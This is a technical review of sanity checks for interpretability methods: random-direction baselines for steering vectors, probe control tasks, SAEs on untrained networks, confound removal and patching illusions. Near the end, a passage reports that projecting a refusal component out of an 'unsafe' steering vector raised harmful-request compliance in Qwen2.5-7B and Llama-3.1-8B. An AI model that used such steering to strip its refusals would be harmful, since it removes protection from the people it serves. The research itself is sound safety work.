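A fair comparison between steering vectors needs an equal strength for each. Equal length does not guarantee this, because a model's output can respond much more to a push in one direction than in another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, instead scale every direction until it changes the model's output on neutral text by the same amount. They measure the change by the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering, which is zero when the two are identical. For a small strength α,

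KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how strongly the output responds to a push in each direction. If g is the gradient of the behaviour score, steering raises the score by about α(g·v). Solving the first formula for α and substituting gives

effect ≈ √(2·KL) · (g·v) / √(vᵀFv)

With the KL divergence fixed, a direction's effect depends on how much it changes the score relative to how much it changes the output as a whole. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have the same g·v, but vᵀFv is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. At equal α they raise the score equally, but the first changes the output four times as much. When the KL divergence is matched, the second vector's α is twice the first's, so it raises the score twice as much.

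The researchers set each strength using only the neutral prompts, so they could not tune it to the behaviour score. The match holds for those prompts over the 16 tokens they measured, but it might not hold for other text.

### One steering vector against 960 random directions

The main experiment used layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The vector was a difference of means over paired texts. On 128 test questions, it raised the model's preference for the intended answer by an average of 4.23 logits (the units of the model's output scores). Luo, Liang and Xuan compared this effect with those of 320 directions from each of three null families:

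| Null family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions with an effect of at least 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.014 |
| Top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.0093 | 0.338 |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.577 |

By the researchers' preset threshold of 0.01, the vector beat the first two families on mean effect but not the third.

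The p-value for one family is (1 + number of directions that do at least as well as the steering vector) / (1 + number of directions). The added 1 counts the steering vector itself. If the steering vector were another draw from the family, it would be equally likely to have any of the 321 ranks. The p-values are 1/321 = 0.0031 for each of the first two families and 5/321 = 0.0156 for the third.

Testing three families gives three chances of a lucky pass, which Holm's correction takes into account. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it:

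- Isotropic: 3 × 1/321 = 0.0093
- Principal components: 2 × 1/321 = 0.0062, raised to 0.0093
- Sign-randomized: 1 × 5/321 = 0.0156

The third family came close to passing. If two directions had scored at or above 4.23 instead of four, its p-value would have been 3/321 = 0.0093, which passes. No family could have passed an earlier screen with 100 directions per family, since even a perfect result gives 3/101 = 0.0297.

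Isotropic random directions are a weak baseline because nearly all of them are almost orthogonal to the steering vector. In d dimensions, their cosines with it have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.014 for the 5,120 coordinates of Qwen3-14B. Even so, they raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect. Small pushes in opposite directions have opposite effects, so if these pushes were small, their average effect would be near zero. The positive average suggests that a push of this size raises the score partly by disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

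The second family is a strict test because the steering vector lay almost entirely within the top eight components, the same subspace as the random directions. For random directions in an eight-dimensional subspace, the mean squared cosine with a vector is one eighth of the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the subspace. A standard deviation of 0.338 therefore puts that share at about 8 × 0.338² = 0.91. The steering vector still beat all 320 random directions.

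### Why random signs can reproduce the original vector

Let dᵢ be the difference in activation between the two texts of pair i. The steering vector is the average of n such differences. A sign-randomized vector flips each one with probability one half:

v(random) = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, with each εᵢ equal to +1 or −1

One might expect the concept to cancel out. To see how much of it remains, let u be the direction of the original vector and pᵢ = dᵢ·u the part of each difference along it. The random vector's component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. It averages zero, but its typical size is rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. The whole random vector has a typical length of rms(‖d‖)/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the typical size of the cosine:

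A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

The number of pairs cancels, so collecting more pairs does not make the random vectors less aligned with the original.

Suppose that each of 100 differences has 3 units along u and 4 units in an unrelated direction at right angles to u, so its length is 5. The original vector has a length of about 3, because the unrelated parts mostly cancel. A random vector typically has a length of 5/√100 = 0.5, with about 0.3 of that along u, so its typical cosine is 0.6. Random signs make the vector about six times shorter, but scaling both vectors to the same output change hides this. For the Qwen3-14B vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577.

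In the extreme case, every pair has exactly the same difference. Every sign-randomized vector then points in the same direction as the original or the opposite direction, and after scaling, about half of them are identical to it. A perfectly consistent concept vector would therefore get a p-value of about 0.5. The comparison becomes harder to pass as the pairs become more consistent, even though researchers hope to find consistent pairs.

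In the experiment, a quarter of the sign-randomized directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93. If the original direction represents resistance to sycophancy, these four probably do too, so their better performance is not evidence that the original is meaningless. The p-value can still be valid if, without the concept, either order of subtraction would be equally likely in each pair. But narrowly failing the test shows only that the vector was not clearly better than close variants made from the same pairs.

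The effect also rises quickly with alignment and then levels off. Luo, Liang and Xuan grouped all 960 random directions by their cosine with the steering vector:

| Average cosine | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect as a share of the original's | −80% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 85% | 91% | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of only 0.3 had almost three quarters of the effect. Strong steering is therefore poor evidence that a researcher has found exactly the right direction. This analysis was not part of the original plan, and it mixes three families that differ in more than alignment.

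The researchers also computed A for 21 combinations of model, concept and layer, using models from two related Qwen series. It ranged from 0.42 to 0.98, so the problem is probably common. They recommend publishing A and the distribution of cosines with any comparison of this kind. Comparing the vectors' lengths before scaling would also help, because scaling discards them (3 against 0.5 in the example). A large gap would show that the pairs differ consistently, but not what the difference is.

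### The tail test and the positive controls

The full test also required the steering vector to beat each family on the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, roughly the 5th percentile, because a vector can have a good average effect while making some answers much worse. It failed to do so against all three families. Its seventh-smallest effect was −1.50, so steering moved at least seven questions the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more.

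The adjusted p-values were 0.969, 0.872 and 0.794. Undoing Holm's correction shows that 310 of the 320 isotropic directions did at least as well as the vector, as did 139 of the principal-component directions and 84 of the sign-randomized ones. A weak direction can do well here by changing little, which may be why the isotropic ones did best. Luo, Liang and Xuan had not measured how good a vector must be to pass this part of the test, so they treat the failure as leaving the claim unproven, not as evidence against the vector.

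A failed test is informative only if a good vector could have passed it, so the researchers later ran positive controls on continuing a text in French and on writing less toxic text. They used 512 test items and 999 directions per family, and took the 26th-smallest effect as the cutoff for the tail.

| Model | Behaviour | Mean effect | Tail effect | Passed the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Yes |
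| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic text | 1.12 | −0.29 | No |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic text | 2.65 | 0.61 | Yes |

So a vector can pass the full test, but these controls randomized the signs differently. Each block of 16 pairs had exactly eight positive and eight negative signs, which cancels any part that all the pairs share. In the example with 3 units along u in every difference, the balanced random vectors would have no component along u. That probably makes them easier to beat, so the controls do not show that a good vector could have passed the version of the test that the sycophancy vector failed. None of the three passes held under a conservative sensitivity analysis that allowed slightly uneven odds (1.1 to 1) between the two signs.

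### Truthfulness or disagreement

In the training pairs for the sycophancy vector, the intended answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". A direction for saying "No" would be as consistent across these pairs as one for truthfulness, and randomizing the signs would disrupt both. Even if the vector had clearly outperformed all three families of controls, the result would not have shown whether it represented truthfulness or saying "No".

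A different experiment could distinguish correcting errors from disagreeing with users. Luo, Liang and Xuan took 64 new facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations, but when the user was right, it lowered that score in three of them. This fits a tendency to disagree with users better than a tendency to correct errors. The exception was Qwen3-14B with one of the scoring methods, but even there, accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 51 to 50 of the 64 facts.

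In human ratings of free-form answers, however, steering raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by 2 in Qwen when the user was wrong. It did not lower that share for either model when the user was right. The vector may help DeepSeek correct errors in open-ended answers. In a separate test on 1,024 new claims, steering did not measurably improve forced-choice accuracy in any of three models.

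### Random labels for probes

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can nearly always separate 200 training texts perfectly, whatever their labels. If each text's label is random, accuracy on new texts falls to about 50%, so a held-out test already detects this kind of memorization. But it doesn't detect when the probe has memorized something that recurs in the new texts, such as a word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for that case. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got one random tag out of 45 and kept it everywhere. A probe can learn this task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on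 the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could have done almost as well by memorizing words. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented selectivity as a standard check.

Selectivity depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random tag.

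The same design works for other structural cues if the random labels follow that cue instead of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* gave every token position its own random label. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes predicted these labels with an average AUROC of 0.615, so position was partly readable. The probes for success or failure reached 0.836. One probe, for Qwen 2.5 7B on a causal judgment task, scored 0.524, slightly below its position control.

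### What a probe can read from an untrained network

A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) averaged the activations of a randomly initialized BERT over each of 300 film-review sentences, and a simple probe predicted sentiment from these averages better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still produced different vectors, so each average depended on which words the sentence contained. Words such as "great" and "terrible" are good evidence of a review's sentiment.

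A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained baseline as on the trained model. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word embeddings. Selectivity differed much more (31.4 against 20.6), which suggests the probe on the trained layer relied less on word identity.

Besides full randomization, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests randomizing a single block or using a partly trained model. For instance, comparing the trained model with one that keeps its embeddings but has everything else randomized shows how much of a result was already present in the embeddings.

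### Describable features without training

SAE features from untrained networks can look just as interpretable as those from trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As in Delisle and Tan's test, the interpretability score measured how well a language model could use an automatic description of a feature to predict where it was active. In many settings, trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models.

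This probably happens because token embeddings already contain the kind of sparse signal that an SAE is trained to find. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so any particular token is rare. Its embedding stays in the residual stream, and random blocks tend to add similar vectors whenever the same token appears. The SAE can therefore learn a feature for "papers", and the description "the word 'papers'" predicts almost perfectly when that feature is active.

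Multiplying by a random matrix doesn't destroy such a structure. If the input is x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero, a weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the few active coefficients remain the same. Heap and colleagues also found in small artificial networks that random blocks can make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more.

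In a further control, the researchers replaced the embedding with fresh random noise each time a token occurred, so the same token no longer had a consistent vector. The scores fell to near chance, which supports the idea that they depend on the tokens.

Automatic descriptions can make features sound more conceptual than they are. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model with entirely random weights, one feature activated on the token "Christian", and two of its three strongest examples were mentions of Hans Christian Andersen. The automatic description linked the feature to religion and technology.

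Heap and colleagues could still distinguish trained models from random ones by measuring how wide a range of tokens activated each feature. In trained models this range grew with depth, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Some features in the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, which is hard to explain by token identity alone.

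### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let each decoder direction move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

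| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper matches fully trained SAEs on every measure, so their conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong. Among the baselines, the random decoder gives the best probe result, and the decoder that stays near its random start gives the best editing result. In the paper's significance tests over several models and layers, full training was better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probes and 20 of 30 for editing.

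A decoder kept near its random start can also learn a good deal about a concept without leaving the allowed range. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction r can be 0.8r + 0.6f, where training freely chooses f at right angles to r. Its cosine with f is 0.6, while random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02.

Automatic interpretability scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start still had a trained encoder, so it is not surprising that it scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the full SAE. The random encoder is a better test, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

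The editing score should be compared with about 0.5, which is what an edit that does nothing would score. The score averages success at changing one fact, such as a city's country, with success at leaving other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing fails completely at the first but succeeds almost completely at the second. In Llama-3-8B, an SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, and fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53. The baselines matched trained SAEs on this score largely because no SAE edited facts well.

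Noise in the benchmarks can hide real differences too. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B repeatedly with different random seeds. For probes on one feature, he found that two single runs must differ by more than about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The random decoder scored 0.029 below the fully trained SAE. Averaging over three seeds, as Korznikov and colleagues did, reduces the noise, but the gap was not significant in their own test either. A version of the benchmark with 113 datasets instead of five was much less noisy.

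The results are still a good reason not to trust a high score by itself. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A larger dictionary also raises the score of a probe on the best single feature, since some of 73,728 features will correlate with almost any label by chance. A researcher who finds an "honesty" feature this way should run the same search on an SAE with a random encoder and on one trained on an untrained model's activations, then compare the best features from all three on new texts.

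## Removing structural components and testing what remains

Random baselines cannot rule out a specific confound such as text length. A researcher who suspects one has to measure how much of the direction it explains, remove that part and test the rest. The following procedure combines checks that researchers often use separately:

1. Regress the direction's coordinate on token position, text length, word frequency and answer probability.
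2. Measure the direction's overlap with the offset and PC1.
3. Project out the unwanted components.
4. Retest the remaining direction on held-out text, new templates and new domains.
5. Intervene along it and compare the effect with matched baselines.

### Measuring the structural part

The regression predicts the coordinate from the structural factors and the concept label together:

v·h = b₀ + b₁·position + b₂·length + b₃·log(word frequency) + b₄·log(answer probability) + b₅·label + error

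If the label's coefficient, b₅, is close to zero, the label explains little beyond the other factors. Position effects are often largest in the first few tokens, so fitting a separate coefficient for each range of positions is safer than assuming a linear effect.

Regression cannot separate factors that always occur together. If the label and text length have a correlation of r, and neither is correlated with the other factors, the standard error of b₅ is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.9 it is 2.3 times as large, and at r = 1 b₅ cannot be estimated. Collecting short deceptive answers and long honest ones reduces the correlation.

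Answer probability needs extra care because it may be an effect of the concept. A model may assign an answer a higher probability because it represents the answer as true, and holding probability fixed would then hide a real truth signal. It is best to run the regression both with and without answer probability.

For the overlap with PC1, the cosine alone can be misleading. Suppose that PC1 holds 97% of the variance, as in GPT-2, and that the rest is spread evenly over the other 767 dimensions. A direction whose cosine with PC1 is only 0.1 has 1% of its squared length along PC1. But the variance of its coordinate, in percent of the total, is

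0.01 × 97 + 0.99 × (3/767) ≈ 0.970 + 0.004

so PC1 accounts for 99.6% of it. A researcher should report this share along with the cosine. Overlap with the offset matters less for reading a direction, since it adds about the same constant to every score, but steering along such a direction also pushes the model along the offset.

### A confound that holds most of the distance

Projecting a direction u of length 1 out of v is the same operation as ablation, applied to the concept vector instead of an activation:

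v(clean) = v − (v·u)u

Suppose two classes of equal size have means that differ by 3 along axis 1, a known confound such as text length, and by 1 along axis 2. Within each class, the standard deviation is 3 along axis 1 and 0.25 along axis 2. Removing axis 1 discards 90% of the squared distance between the means (9 out of 9 + 1 = 10). But relative to the spread within each class, the means differ by 3/3 = 1 along axis 1 and 1/0.25 = 4 along axis 2, so the remaining axis separates the classes far better than the removed one.

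The table gives the accuracy of three directions for independent, normally distributed coordinates, with the threshold halfway between the class means. The last column reverses the confound, so the means differ by (−3, 1).

| Direction | Same confound | Reversed confound |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 1) | 71% | 33% |
| Axis 1 removed, (0, 1) | 98% | 98% |
| Best linear classifier on the original data, (0.33, 16) | 98% | 97% |

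Projecting out the noisy axis is unnecessary for the best classifier here, because that classifier already gives the axis little weight. The projection matters most for a difference of means, which does not account for the spread within each class.

Projecting an axis out of a probe can make a confound worse. Suppose an activation is (n, c + n), where c is the concept and n is a confound. A probe with weights (−1, 1) returns exactly c, because it uses the first coordinate to cancel the confound in the second. Projecting out the first axis leaves weights of (0, 1), which return c + n. It is better to remove the axis from the activations, retrain the probe, and then repeat the regression, because in this example the retrained probe's output would still contain n. For a difference of means, removing the axis from the vector gives the same result as removing it from the activations.

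### When projection deletes the concept

A model may represent the concept partly along the confound direction. If the two directions have a cosine of ρ, projecting out the confound direction shortens the concept vector to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. A cosine of 0.6 leaves 80% of the length, and a cosine of 0.95 leaves 31%.

Suppose both classes have the same distribution of text lengths, but their mean activations still differ by (4, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 along each axis. Axis 1 varies with length but here also carries the concept, so removing it lowers the accuracy of the best linear classifier from 98% to 69%. Axis 1 accounts for 94% of the squared distance between the means, about as much as in the first example, so we cannot use that share to judge whether removal is safe.

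A loss of accuracy after projecting out axis 1 could mean either that the original direction was an artifact or that the projection removed the concept. Comparing texts of the same length can distinguish the two cases. If the classes still differ along axis 1, the axis contains more than length. When texts balanced for length are available, a difference of means computed from them already excludes the average effect of length, so there is less reason to project anything out.

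### Cleaning emotion vectors with neutral text

Researchers often don't know what the confounds are, so they estimate them from texts that lack the concept. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., Anthropic, 2026) did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the mean across emotions. They also ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough components to explain 50% of the variance, and projected these out of the emotion vectors.

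Cleaning the vectors removed some of the token-to-token fluctuation, but the qualitative findings were the same with the uncleaned vectors. The cleaning therefore did not create the findings, though it also seems to have changed little of importance. Sofroniew and colleagues say that some confounds from the story dataset probably remain.

The 50% rule removes very different amounts from different models. If PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance, the rule removes only PC1. If the variance is spread out, it removes many components, some of which may overlap with emotion, since neutral texts can still differ in formality or urgency. Starting at the 50th token avoids the massive activation at the first token. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) instead averages over all tokens in its stories, so a first-token spike could make its vectors partly reflect story length. Its projection, based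 on 40 neutral stories, might remove this effect if those stories also vary in length.

The projection does not remove vocabulary associated with an emotion. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) applied nearly the same method to static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. He averaged each story's word vectors, subtracted the mean of the other emotions, and projected out components from neutral dialogues. The stories covered 12 emotions and were written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. On 188 stories about held-out topics, the resulting directions separated each emotion from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84–0.88.

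Cleaning and testing on held-out topics are therefore not enough to show that a model represents an emotion rather than the words that usually accompany it. Barenholtz used new stories written to the same prompt because Anthropic's were not public. His result does not show how much of the signal in Claude comes from vocabulary, and it does not address steering.

The result of one of Anthropic's tests is harder to explain by vocabulary. The researchers kept the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. The activations along the emotion vectors, measured just before the model's reply, changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. The versions share nearly every word, so the average word vector would barely change. Tests like this hold the structure fixed and vary the meaning, in line with the definition of a structural direction.

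*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extends the method to new domains by building vectors for six emotions from seven sources, including stories by three language models, photographs of real faces and synthetic images. The style of a single story writer could not explain agreement between a vector built from stories and one built from faces.

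### Planting a confound

A cleaning method is easiest to judge when the researcher knows what it should remove. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) planted a topic confound in the training texts for ten concepts. They sorted the texts into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the texts from a single group.

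Their method keeps directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. It centres all activations on the mean of the class means and computes a matrix S for each class, which is the class's covariance plus the outer product of its mean with itself. It then takes the leading k eigenvectors of

A = S(target) − r · (average S of the other classes)

and projects the target's mean onto them. The weight r sets how strongly the method penalizes variation in the other classes. The method needs concept labels but no topic labels.

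The table compares steering results for vectors from the skewed data. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

| Vector | Steering score | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|
| Target mean minus mean of all classes | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| The same vector after contrastive projection | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Topic direction removed using topic labels | 0.583 | 0 |

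The first vector scored 0.565 with the natural mix of topics. With the skewed data, 72% of the vector's squared length was along the topic direction (0.849² ≈ 0.72). Removing that part left a vector that steered slightly better than the one from the natural mix. Similarly, the 90% discarded in the worked example was less useful than what remained.

The method works here because the other classes also vary by topic. Suppose the target class has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 along the topic axis, and the other classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The axis then scores (2² + 1) − 4r, which is 1 for r = 1 and −3 for r = 2, so whether the method keeps the topic axis can depend on r. The method would tend to keep a confound that occurs only in the target class, such as the page template of the only website its texts came from, because it would look like part of the concept.

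The projection can also discard the concept. With only two classes, the centred means are exact opposites, so they have the same outer product. At r = 1 the outer products cancel, and A is the difference between the two covariances. The method then keeps directions along which the target class varies more, whether or not the class means differ there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the r = 1 version still raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 51.8 to 79.9. If the truthful and untruthful sentences were the only classes, this gain came from a subspace chosen without regard to the difference between their means. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that the projection isolated truthfulness.

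### Reversing the confound

Karlekar and colleagues used their reversed test data to evaluate a method, CARE, that requires training data from several "environments", such as plain and role-play prompts. For an example from environment z, it fits

score = w·h + w(z)·h + b

where w is the same in every environment and w(z) is a correction at right angles to w. In a new environment with no correction of its own, a researcher can use w alone.

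One task was to classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects came in simple phrases and 95% of plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. A probe that detected only the relative clause would be 95% accurate on similar data, 50% accurate on data with no link between number and relative clauses, and 5% accurate on data with the link reversed. In layer 10 of GPT-2, the difference of means scored 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.0% under these three conditions.

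The table compares the difference of means with CARE's shared direction on similar and reversed data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the original continuation, such as "are" after a plural subject, divided by the probability of the opposite one, after an intervention on reversed data. A value below 1 means the intervention made the opposite continuation the more likely one.

| Task and direction | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, reversed data | Likelihood ratio, reversed data |
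|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-2: difference of means | 93.3% | 6.0% | 0.31 |
| Number, GPT-2: CARE | 99.4% | 84.5% | 11.2 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B: difference of means | 94.7% | 44.0% | 0.044 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B: CARE | 91.0% | 81.5% | 0.010 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B: difference of means | 95.3% | 24.0% | 3.45 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B: CARE | 95.9% | 44.5% | 9.10 |

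CARE's direction lost much less accuracy in GPT-2 and Gemma. In layer 10 of Qwen, its accuracy also fell below 50%, so a confound can survive a method designed to remove it. In Gemma, CARE was less accurate than the difference of means on similar data, which shows why researchers should not choose between directions on such data alone.

Karlekar and colleagues also tested their Gemma directions on a new dataset of 400 prompts. CARE's shared direction identified harmful requests with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the next-best method. The new prompts were a balanced sample, half plain and half adversarial, so prompt style alone predicted harmfulness much less well than in the training data.

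To test whether the corrections w(z) carry part of the concept, the researchers gave each example the correction for the wrong environment. In artificial data where one direction carried the whole concept, the swap barely changed accuracy. Where the two environments encoded the concept in conflicting ways, the swap greatly lowered accuracy. A component that differs between environments is therefore not always a confound. The model may represent the same concept differently in each environment, in which case projecting out the difference would remove part of the concept.

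### Splitting a vector into parts

Sometimes the unwanted component is meaningful. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) examined a difference of means between unsafe and safe exchanges. They paired each unsafe activation with its nearest safe one, subtracted, and trained an SAE with 16 features on the differences. They then had language models describe how each feature changed the output, and kept the features with clear, distinct effects.

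To measure consistency, they steered the model on 128 instructions, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer, and computed how similar these names were. For the unsafe vector in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average similarity was 0.193, compared with 0.551 for the individual features. In layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B, the whole vector scored higher (0.504 against 0.438) because it mostly produced text about cyberattacks.

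Consistency also rose when the researchers applied the same selection to randomly chosen activation differences, without the SAE, so selection explains part of the improvement. In most settings the SAE still produced more usable directions and more consistent ones. However, a direction can be consistent without representing a concept. For example, one feature from a medical dataset simply increased the use of the word "patients".

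Some features of the unsafe vector made the model refuse or withhold details. Hiramatsu and colleagues projected one of these out and steered with what remained of the vector. On a benchmark of compliance with harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the original vector in layer 13, and 0.352 with the edited vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same steps raised the score from 0.014 to 0.084 in layer 15 but had almost no effect in layer 23 (0.006 to 0.008).

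The vector therefore contained components with opposing effects, at least in the earlier layers. Rescaling the vector to its original length after the removal also strengthens the remaining components. Removing an unrelated direction with the same cosine to the vector would control for this.

### Why a successful intervention is not final proof

In CARE's GPT-2 results, the direction that was worse at classifying subjects was better at steering the model. The difference of means misclassified 94% of subjects in the reversed data, yet intervening along it changed the verb as intended. CARE's direction classified 84.5% of them correctly, but intervening along it did not reverse the model's preference. One possible explanation is that the difference of means has a large component for relative clauses and a small one for grammatical number. The large component would dominate the classification,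 while the choice between "is" and "are" may depend mostly on the small one.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a case where the direction that appears to carry a concept does not carry it at all in normal operation. They studied activation patching, which runs a model on text B but copies in part of an activation from text A. Patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

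h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B))v

Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden vector is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third coordinate carries the number to the output. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output but is zero for every input x. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out the third coordinate, changes the hidden vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5.

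The direction's variation comes from the disconnected first coordinate, and its effect on the output comes from the dormant second coordinate, which changes only when someone intervenes. The patch still gives exactly the output expected if the direction carried x.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John hands someone a bottle of milk, and had to name the recipient, "Mary". They trained one direction inside a feed-forward block and another in the residual stream just after it, each to carry the order of the two names. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed and how often the prediction changed to the other name. A value over 100% means that the patch reversed the preference on average.

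| What the patch replaced | Preference removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward block had a large effect, although replacing the whole activation did not. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of that effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. Similar misleading directions appeared even when the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones, which suggests that these directions come from the geometry and not from anything the block learned.

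Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about how networks distribute information. Several of these researchers had developed the search method that found the direction. Wu and colleagues argue that the check for a disconnected part also rejects good explanations, including the toy network's third coordinate. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

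This calculation leaves the remaining part at its shorter length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1 would increase the loss, but rescaling actually reduces the loss, because the output becomes exactly 5. Rescaling what remains of the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5. The toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden space, so any direction that affects the output reduces to that one once its disconnected part is removed. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check is sound. A real feed-forward block has an output with hundreds of dimensions, so the check can distinguish between directions there.

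Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They consider a patch that removes 46.7% of the preference but changes only 4.2% of predictions a failure to find the variable. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that removes half of the preference matters. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only produce the one answer it was trained on.

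The two groups' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues changed the prediction in about 70% of cases with a direction in the residual stream and in 4% with a direction in the feed-forward block. Both results are reasons to search in the residual stream, test on new examples and compare the direction with a patch of the whole activation.

It is a warning sign when patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that this happens even with the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues endorse (140.7% against 123.6%). Makelov and colleagues also supported this direction with evidence of how later attention heads use it, which the size of the effect could not provide.

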